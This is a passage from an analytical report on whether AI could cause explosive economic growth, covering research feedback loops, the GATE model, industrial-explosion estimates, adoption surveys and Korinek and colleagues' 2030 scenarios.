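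Spending offers another way to estimate the effect. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much 1% more AI labour adds to research. Older data on the trade-off between training AI and running it suggest that one more index point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, the loop reaches the threshold when AI labour takes about half of the research budget, while at 15% even the whole budget would barely be enough. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share that AI labour actually takes, but think it is still small compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

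### How much AI helps researchers

The 9% figure is based on engineers' opinions of their own productivity, and the best-known experiment gives a reason to distrust such opinions. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

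That trial is a poor guide to AI research in 2026. It tested much older tools on short tasks in large, mature projects, where the programmers already knew the code and had less to gain from help. METR repeated the trial in late 2025 with 57 programmers, but warned that the programmers had been selective about which tasks they submitted and had not recorded their time reliably. If they held back tasks they would hate to do without AI, the repeat trial missed the work where AI helps most.

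More recent evidence comes mostly from surveys and company records. In METR's survey of early 2026, technical workers estimated their productivity gain at 1.4-fold to twofold. If that range applied to Anthropic, the gain per index point would be only 2% to 4%. Anthropic has also reported that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code to its software each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But AI can write long programs as easily as short ones, so lines of code may greatly overstate the increase in useful work.

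Even an accurate measure of coding speed would overstate the effect on research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the researcher's work as a whole is only 1.6 times as fast. Waiting for experiments reduces the gain further. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high for their purpose, which strengthens their conclusion that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period.

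But AI may be starting to help with the rest of the job. In 2026, Anthropic published a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Estimates of the size of the gain vary widely across the surveys, but all of them show it rising.

### Two conditions instead of one

AI progress can mean doing more research tasks or doing the same tasks more cheaply, and a single measure of AI labour combines the two. In Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a software intelligence explosion requires both. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, a laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more of them. An explosion therefore requires two returns to be above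 1, and the smaller one determines how progress develops in the long run.

**Efficiency.** Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing, on tasks it can already do, has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The number of research staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two continuous growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

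No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In METR's tests, longer tasks become rarer at a rate that implies each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing. At an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, the share of work that needs people is shrinking 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

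Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is how often an explosion happens in this model when the inputs vary over ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, because efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws.

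Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion. Among the fastest fifth, 85% did. Tadepalli combined four sources that disagree widely:

| What the source measures | Yearly improvement | Return if used alone |
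|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training techniques that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

Data on the cost of running models are closest to what the theory requires, so they get half the weight. But they cover only a few open models over about a year and a half, and the other three sources measure training. Using only the running costs would put the central estimate further above 1, though the true value could still be below 1.

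The capability estimate is less certain. Only 15 tasks in the sample took people longer than four hours, and Tadepalli's extrapolation to longer tasks depends on them. Including every task above one hour lowers the return from 3.45 to about 1.4, which still meets the condition. A greater concern is that METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research. If AI learns messier tasks more slowly, the test overstates how quickly the human share is shrinking.

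Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which makes an explosion too easy. But in the model AI never takes over every research task, and judgment better than the best human researcher's counts only as extra efficiency. These two assumptions may make an explosion too hard.

### Why the answers differ

These calculations use much of the same data but describe different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson start when AI can do all software research. Tadepalli assumes AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent pace and asks whether progress eventually accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI has helped so far. The feedback loop can be too weak to sustain itself in 2026 but strong enough once AI has taken over most research, so Cunningham and colleagues' result does not contradict the other two.

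Ho and Whitfill disagree with Tadepalli about whether to count chips as research effort. Tadepalli divides efficiency progress by the growth of research staff alone, while Ho and Whitfill also count the computing used for experiments. Including it would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. Both choices are defensible for describing the past. But if experiments contributed much of the progress, AI labour on a fixed stock of chips cannot replace everything that produced it, and 1.07 is too optimistic.

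Both calculations combine data from different periods, which adds to the confusion. Tadepalli's figures for staff growth start in late 2022, while two of the four efficiency measures cover 2012 to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues combine an older estimate of algorithmic progress with more recent growth in staff and chips. If algorithms have improved faster since the laboratories expanded, both calculations understate the return.

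Laboratories already have much of the information that would narrow these differences. The most useful figures would be how much computing each new model needs to train and run at a fixed level of performance, and how research spending is split among staff, experiments and AI labour. With several years of both, outsiders could calculate the return to research without relying on published papers or total staff numbers.

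Measuring how better models affect research requires an experiment, and Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity. A laboratory could, for example, give some teams a new model a few months before the others and compare their progress on real training problems. This would provide far better evidence than asking engineers how much faster they feel, although distinguishing a 9% gain from a 15% gain would require many teams.

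Anthropic has started to measure automation directly. Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each kind by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. They published only the overall shares. If Anthropic released the individual ratings and updated them regularly, Tadepalli's capability condition would no longer depend on extrapolating from 15 long test tasks.

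## Investment, factories and energy

An AI that can do every job still needs chips to run on, and for physical work it needs a machine to control. Turning better AI into more output therefore requires building chip plants, data centres, power stations, robots and robot factories, and mining the metal for all of them. A chip plant alone usually takes about two years from the start of construction to production. Someone also has to pay for these projects long before they earn anything.

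Unlike Davidson's model, *GATE* calculates how much investment in AI would be worthwhile for an economy, and it makes rapid construction expensive. It is a good test case because its developers published results they did not believe.

### The GATE model

The three parts of *GATE* form a loop. Spending on chips, chip research and software research produces effective compute. Some of this compute trains AI that can do more tasks, and the rest runs AI workers on tasks AI can already do. AI workers, people and ordinary machines then produce output, part of which funds the next round of spending.

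An imaginary planner decides how much of each year's output to consume and how much to invest. The planner wants people to consume as much as possible over time, but values consumption less the later it comes. By default, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop.

Adjustment costs are the extra expense of expanding quickly instead of slowly. A chipmaker that wants to double its capacity within a year has to outbid others for specialised equipment and pay builders to work nights. With the default settings of *GATE*, the cost of adding chips is

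cost = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

where x is the amount added in a year, and both x and the cost are relative to the value of the existing stock. For other capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, the cost is x + x²/2. Dividing by x shows how much more each unit costs than it would if the economy expanded slowly:

| Added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Chips | Other capital |
|---|---|---|
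| 10% | 1.3 times the normal price | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times | 1.25 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| 200% | 39 times | 2 times |

The planner can always buy more chips earlier, but spreading the purchases over several years soon becomes cheaper. The cost estimates for other capital draw loosely on studies of past investment, including British data from 1970 to 2000. The much steeper costs for chips are based on a judgment about how hard the supply chain is to expand.

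### Growth of 23% in 2027

Potlogea and Ho (2025), who worked on the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that its default prediction is 23% growth in world output in 2027. They considered this extremely unlikely to come true. In the model, growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, although explosive growth requires 50% to 70%.

Such high growth depends mostly on how quickly AI automates tasks in the model, as in the dispute over weak links. As a rough calculation, suppose that AI workers become unlimited in 30% of tasks and people move to the other 70%. With the model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.6, output rises by 80% even without new machinery. That is growth of about 22% a year if the change takes three years, but only 2% a year if it takes thirty.

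The developers looked for missing mechanisms that might tame the model, and added three optional frictions:

- **Research spillovers.** Much of the benefit of AI research goes to other companies, so developers invest as if their research were only a tenth as productive as it is.
- **Investor uncertainty.** Investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- **No job changes.** People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

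With all three switched on, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The test is demanding in one respect, because it assumes displaced workers stay idle, when in reality many would find other work. In the rough calculation above, keeping them idle cuts the gain in output from 80% to 43%.

The model's investment figures are even less realistic. By default, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The reasoning is that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner could be worth trillions. Adding research spillovers barely changes this share, but also adding investor uncertainty lowers it to about 15%.

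The model's developers estimated that actual spending on AI computing in 2024 was about $200 billion. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) puts planned investment in data centres at $5 trillion for 2026 to 2030. That averages $1 trillion a year, slightly less than 1% of world output. World output is still growing by about 3% a year, so growth would have to rise almost eightfold to reach the model's default figure for 2027.

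Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the investment gap. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, may not know what it will cost to automate physical work, or may assume that the future will resemble the past. Investors may also see that the model is wrong in some important way. Even so, Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Storm draws the opposite conclusion and expects the data-centre boom to prove a bubble and burst.

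The gap is weak evidence of underinvestment because, even with the uncertainty friction, the planner knows exactly how much computing it takes to automate the first 30% of tasks and is unsure only whether automation will continue after that. Real investors do not know whether the next tenfold increase in computing will automate 1% of tasks or 20%.

Potlogea and Ho also worried that adding bottlenecks until the results looked plausible would force the model to give the answer they wanted, so they left the frictions off by default. Their concern is reasonable, but leaving out a friction assumes its size is zero, which is also implausible. A better safeguard would be to estimate each friction from separate evidence before looking at its effect on growth. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* acknowledges that the model still needs calibration with real-world data before it can give realistic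 predictions. Some of the model's omissions also make growth too slow. For example, technology outside AI never improves in the model, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine or materials.

### When spending on chips outgrows the economy

Spending on computing cannot keep growing much faster than the economy that pays for it. If it started at $1 trillion a year and tripled annually, it would exceed today's world output in a little over four years, or in about seven if it doubled annually. The practical limit is lower, because some output must go to consumption and to investment in the rest of the economy. The United States spends about 13% of its GDP on structures, equipment and housing. If the world invested the same share, AI spending that tripled every year would absorb all of that investment within two and a half years.

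Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in computing would affect AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, and assume that better algorithms come only from computing spent on experiments, however many researchers a laboratory has. Their model then gives a simple rule:

growth of the time horizon = c · growth of computing

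where c is a constant that they estimate from past data. If computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

The effect would be larger if AI's share of output stopped growing altogether. Spending on computing would then grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. *GATE* assumes that computing per dollar initially improves by about 28% a year, so total computing would grow by a little over 30% a year. In OpenAI's past data, computing and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held, the horizon would double about every two and a half years instead of every seven months.

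The rule depends on the assumption that researchers' labour doesn't matter, which excludes a software intelligence explosion from the start, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a fairly stable relationship between training compute and the time horizon. But it did not test where better algorithms come from. The horizon has also grown much faster since 2023 than the seven-month doubling trend they used. Unless growth in training compute sped up by as much, something else has contributed, and software is the obvious candidate.

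The financial limit also rises with output. If AI raised economic growth to 20% a year, spending on chips could grow by 20% a year without taking a larger share of output. The limit therefore matters most if AI becomes very expensive to develop before it does much for the economy. In Davidson's model, too, if automating half of all tasks raised output by only 50%, instead of doubling it, there would be less money for the chips and research needed to automate the other half.

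### An economy that builds its own workers

Money would be less of a constraint if machines could do all the work, including building more machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. The estimate is based on official US tables of what about 400 industries buy from each other, and on data about the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

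Consider an economy with only one industry. For each dollar of yearly output, it uses up 40 cents of materials, spends 10 cents replacing worn-out machines, and needs machines worth $1. That leaves 50 cents to spend on new machines, so the economy can grow by

(1 − 0.4 − 0.1) / 1 = 50% a year

For hundreds of industries, the calculation finds the mix that lets them all grow together at the fastest possible rate without any running short of what another produces. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

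*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer series that sets out the calculation, begins with free labour and adds costs one at a time. Each row of this table includes everything in the rows above it:

| Included in the calculation | Doubling time with today's factory hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
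| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel extraction | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and install new capital | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption of about half the surplus | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

A doubling time of 3.0 years means growth of about 26% a year. Every other figure in the table is above 30%, the threshold for explosive growth. However, the calculation measures physical output, and GDP could behave differently.

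Robots add little to the doubling time because they pay for themselves quickly. The calculation assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, doing work that would otherwise cost a company about $260,000 a year at $30 an hour. The robot would earn back its price in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with today's factory hours would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1.

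The estimate assumes no new technology beyond what full automation requires, and that production methods stay as they were in 2017. This is probably too cautious, since companies designed those methods around human workers. But full automation is a very large assumption. Today's robots do not have the dexterity or intelligence to replace every physical worker, and Binder says current AI systems are not close to doing all cognitive work either.

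Binder argues that a few unautomated tasks would not change much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everybody could move to that task. This assumes that everybody can do that task. If it is surgery or maintaining chip-making equipment, training enough people could take many years.

### Getting there from today's economy

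The one-year doubling time applies to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, up from 1% today, and construction 20%, up from 5%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition with 71 industries and requires that people never consume less than they do now.

Machinery output can double within months because it starts low. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. If half of all output is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, utilities take 4.3 years to double their output and another 2.3 years to double it again. If 30% is invested and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

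Someone could therefore expect full automation but no explosive growth in its first few years. The same calculation implies that low investment would not hold growth back for long. In a simplified version, investors put 13% of GDP into the automated part of the economy each year, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. The automated part doubles every year, so it makes up the 130-fold difference in investment, which is about seven doublings, in about seven years.

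The transition model's main weakness is that it cannot show shortages within an industry. It groups the most advanced chips with ordinary circuit boards in one of its 71 industries, but a circuit-board factory cannot make advanced chips. Critics of Davidson's forecast have raised a similar problem. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and if a war destroyed its plants, progress in chips might stop for around 20 months until a competitor caught up. The competitor would then match the quality of TSMC's chips, but replacing the lost quantity would require new plants, which take about two years each to build.

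Robots could also be in short supply, because few companies make their parts in large numbers. The transition model requires more than 20 million robots by its fourth year if factories run day and night. A study by Epoch AI, which the series cites as a check, found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. That makes the number of robots look achievable, but it doesn't show that they would be good enough to do the work.

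The model also starts after all the necessary AI and robots have been invented. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, followed by fully automated factories. Growth would be slower in that earlier stage, because investment could not yet increase the number of workers.

### Delays and scarce inputs

Some of these obstacles happen only once. A war over Taiwan, or a slow start to robot production, would delay growth by a few years without changing how fast the economy grows afterward. Construction time affects every new generation of factories, so it slows growth permanently but doesn't stop it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy with round-the-clock factories doubles in 0.9 years if buildings are ready immediately. If each building takes two years to become useful, the doubling time rises to 1.4 years and stays there.

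An input that nobody can produce more of could eventually stop explosive growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that adding machines and AI workers must bring diminishing returns unless technology also advances. Its example is Qatar, where migrant workers are in almost unlimited supply and each additional worker is worth very little. But Qatar added workers much faster than everything else they needed. If an economy doubles its workers, factories, power stations and mines together, returns diminish only because of what it cannot double, such as land and ore.

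*GATE* has a term for such fixed inputs, but its default weight is zero, so land and natural resources do not limit growth unless a user changes the setting. Multiplying every other input by ten multiplies output by 8.9 if the weight is 0.05, and by five if it is 0.3, the highest value the developers consider. If technology stood still, either weight would eventually slow growth, but at 0.05 the economy could become many times larger first.

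Metals are unlikely to be the scarce input. Average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so miners have to process four times as much rock for each tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much capital, the automated economy's growth rate would fall by about a hundredth.

Oil would run short much sooner, because building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the recoverable reserves. Burning coal instead would severely damage the climate. If the economy switched entirely to electricity, at the costs expected for 2030, its doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to about 1.4 with nuclear power, or 1.5 with solar panels and batteries. These figures do not include construction delays, which could matter a great deal for nuclear plants.

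The most distant limit is heat, because computing warms its surroundings. *GATE* caps the world's usable computing at the amount that would consume 1% of the energy the Earth gives off. That is about 20 billion times the computing the paper assumes was available for AI in 2025.

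## Delays in adoption and job reallocation

Chips, factories and power stations add little to output until firms use AI. Anton Korinek, who heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even an AI able to "do amazing things" will have no economic impact if nobody uses it.

An AI goes through four stages before it has its full effect on the economy:

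1. Capability: the AI can do a task, at least in a test.
2. Availability: somebody sells a product that does the task under working conditions.
3. Adoption: firms and workers use the product.
4. Reorganised use: firms change jobs, procedures and prices to get the most out of it.

An example in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, starts with developers creating a better language model. Another company builds the model into a legal research tool, and law firms then have to buy the tool in large numbers. In the last stage, a firm might hire fewer junior lawyers or stop charging by the hour. The diffusion lag is the time between capability and wide use.

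Davidson's simulation assumes no delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it for that task. *GATE* assumes the same, as long as there are enough chips to run the AI. Jones and Tonetti estimate how many tasks machines actually perform, so their historical automation rate of 1.7% a year already includes the time firms took to adopt each machine. Adding a further delay to their baseline would count adoption time twice, unless firms adopt AI more slowly than they adopted earlier machines.

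Slow adoption may also have distorted estimates of the return to research. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, describes a study of American firms by Teresa Fort and colleagues. Using more than four decades of data, they found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that ideas still help firms grow about as much as before. Something else has slowed the growth of all firms. EIG suggests several possible causes, including a slower spread of ideas from the leading firms to the rest. If that is right, the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy partly reflects slow adoption, and ideas are not getting harder to find as quickly as it implies. Estimates for AI algorithms avoid this problem, because a laboratory can measure an algorithm's efficiency before any other firm uses it.

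### How factories switched to electricity

The electric motor is the best-known example of a long delay in adoption. Before electricity, a single steam engine usually drove a whole factory. It turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and arranged machines by how much power they needed.

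The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. Many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But the change required new buildings, new machines, cheap power from the electricity companies, and engineers who knew how to plan such a factory.

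The economist Paul David wrote in 1990 that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and slightly more than half by the early 1920s. Manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster only then, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

Much of the delay made financial sense because an old factory still earned money, and its owner had little reason to demolish it until the savings from a new one covered the cost of building it. AI software runs on computers that most offices already own, which removes one cause of the delay, but companies still need to redesign the work. The owners who installed one big motor had adopted electricity without reorganising their factories around it, and a company that gives its staff a chatbot may be in the same position.

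### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which allows for very large effects. They distinguish inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. According to You On AI's guide to the paper, they use electrification as their model because the factory floor, the supply chain and the labour market all had to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI to transform the economy over decades, and rejected fast-takeoff scenarios.

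They have since shifted their emphasis. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, announced a research organisation that will study bottlenecks to AI's effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the transformation of society will be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in AI, but the four theses defining their position no longer include a timescale.

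Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Sceptics often point out, for example, that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, without asking whether trials could become faster too. If institutions can change, governments and firms can shorten the diffusion lag, so a growth model shouldn't treat it as a constant.

Their other reason for caution is that they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked frontier AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, some of what looks like slow adoption may be due to AI not yet being able to do the work.

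### Breadth, intensity and productivity

Surveys of AI use give very different results, even for the same country in the same months. The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper based on a more detailed version of this survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. By the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% of firms used AI, according to a government paper covered by TechInformed. Older Census figures are not comparable because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

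*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia over roughly the same period. Most took part through panels run by central banks, which verify participants' identities and do not pay them. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI. Altiorem's summary of the paper gives a figure of 78% for the American firms.

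Surveys of workers fall in between. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. A study by Gallup and two partners found that 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026). Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026 range from 16% to 53%, depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted as a user (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

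| Who was asked, in the United States | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms (Census, late 2025) | AI in any business function | 18% |
| Same firms, weighted by employees | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Senior executives (late 2025) | Firm uses AI | 78% |
| Individuals (November 2025) | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| Employees (Gallup, 2026) | A few times a year or more | 53% |
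| Employees (Gallup, 2026) | At least weekly | 28% |
| Employees (Gallup, 2026) | Daily | 16% |

Firm size explains part of the difference between 18% and 78%. Yotzov and colleagues attribute the wide range of earlier estimates to timing, wording, the mix of firms, and who answers. All the figures in the table measure how many firms or people use AI at all. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

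Intensity of use is much lower. The executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using AI, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Of the firms in the Census data that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Kemp reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate. We would expect this from firms that have adopted AI but not reorganised around it.

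Among the executives, 89% reported that AI had not affected sales per employee, a measure of productivity, over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. They expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.25%. However, the survey cannot include firms that don't yet exist, which may be the most likely to build their work around AI. The executives also answered before the much stronger models of 2026 appeared.

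AI can be widely used and still have a tiny effect on productivity. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it in about a tenth of the cases where it could help. AI therefore contributed to only 1.4% of work. If it made that work about 40% more productive, and labour earned 60% of income, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.3%. Few executives would notice such a small change in their own firm.

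### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the same calculation to build scenarios for the American economy to 2030. Their model, published by the Anthropic Institute, is unusual among economic models of AI because it has separate terms for what AI can do and how widely people use it. They do not treat the scenarios as forecasts or assign them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
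|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
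| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Capability and use are multiplied together, so halving either one has the same effect. If people in the extreme scenario used AI in only 20% of the cases where it could help, it would do 10% of the economy's work instead of 30%. The starting value for capability includes some adoption, though, because Korinek and colleagues base it on tasks for which people already use Anthropic's model Claude.

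For growth to reach 15%, the share of work done with AI has to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, and AI has to double productivity on that work and do nearly all of it alone. Better productivity by itself would raise GDP by only about 13%. Most of the rest of the 32% increase in the extreme scenario comes from extra investment, which makes the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for each 1% rise in the return on it, which they acknowledge is more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. If it rose by only 1% for each 1% rise in the return, GDP would be 21% higher instead of 32%.

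Even the extreme scenario reaches only half of the 30% threshold for explosive growth, partly because of what the model leaves out. It has no robots. Better ideas also don't make AI more capable, because Korinek and colleagues choose the path of AI progress in advance. Growth would eventually slow as less cognitive work remained for AI to take over. The model can be used to estimate what a given rate of AI progress and adoption would do to the economy, but not whether that progress would sustain itself.

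The Census survey allows a rough check on the assumed speed of adoption. In each scenario, AI use follows an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year: about 1.3 in the modest scenario, 1.7 in the substantial one and 2.1 in the extreme one. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 21% in about six months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of roughly 1.5. That falls between the modest and substantial scenarios, but the survey measures how many firms use AI, and use within each firm could be growing much faster. Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios differ little until after 2027.

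The median American in their survey of 10,980 adults expected that in 2030 AI would match professionals on six of eight sample tasks, but that people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Putting each person's answers into the model gives a median gain in GDP of 8.6%, close to the gain in the substantial scenario.

### When workers have to change jobs

The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62%, and everyone else. AI directly affects only the cognitive workers. As it takes over their tasks, some of them have to move to occupations such as construction or care, where demand is rising.

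Three things slow the movement of workers from cognitive work into other occupations. First, a software engineer looking for work as an electrician is much less likely to find a job than someone with experience. Korinek and colleagues base this on American data in which, in normal times, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it outside cognitive work. For their two faster scenarios, they assume that switching is harder because many people would be trying to do it at once. Second, employers in the growing occupations advertise only some of the jobs they need to fill each month. Third, wages in cognitive work fall slowly, so firms lay people off instead of keeping them at lower pay.

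In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth and 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Wages in cognitive work end up 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher.

These frictions affect workers much more than they affect growth. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately, almost nobody would be out of work for long, but cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI and GDP would be 37% higher. If wages adjusted very slowly, a quarter of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but GDP would be 29% higher. *GATE*'s optional friction has a larger effect because it keeps displaced workers idle forever. The true effect probably lies between the two, since Korinek and colleagues assume that people who change occupation immediately earn as much as others in their new occupation.

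### AI that works like an employee

AI that could do a whole job might require much less reorganisation than earlier technologies such as electric motors, because firms already know how to take on a new worker. Such an AI could read the company's manuals, use the same software as its colleagues, and ask questions when instructions were unclear. Unlike electric motors, it could also help plan the reorganisation. Since every copy would have the same skills, a company that had trained one AI accountant could run a thousand copies of it.

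This is a good reason to expect AI to be adopted faster than electricity was, but the history of electrification also suggests that the gains from easy adoption may be limited. The large electric motor that replaced the steam engine was easy to install because it fitted the old factory, and it brought only modest gains for the same reason. AI workers who fit into existing offices might similarly spend much of their time waiting for people to approve their work. They would still raise output more than the motor did, because a firm could hire many more of them.

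The argument also depends on AI that can handle a whole job, including the parts that are hard to specify or check. Current systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but this is different from being responsible for a project for a year. An AI that needs a person to divide up the work and check the results is closer to a tool, and firms have to reorganise to use tools well.

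AI laboratories face fewer of these obstacles. They build the systems, can use them first, and employ people who understand them. Anthropic's engineers were reporting large productivity gains from AI when only about a fifth of American firms used it. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not directly slow AI research, so evidence about ordinary businesses is largely irrelevant to whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, though it is much more relevant to when GDP would respond.

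### A delay or a speed limit

Suppose technology initially allows output to grow by 2% a year, and this rate doubles every two years. The table compares immediate adoption with two kinds of slow adoption. In one, firms adopt every advance four years late. In the other, firms can never change fast enough for output to grow by more than 5% a year.

| Year | Growth with immediate adoption | Growth with a four-year delay | Growth with a 5% speed limit |
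|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| 6 | 16% | 4% | 5% |
| 8 | 32% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 64% | 16% | 5% |
| 12 | 128% | 32% | 5% |

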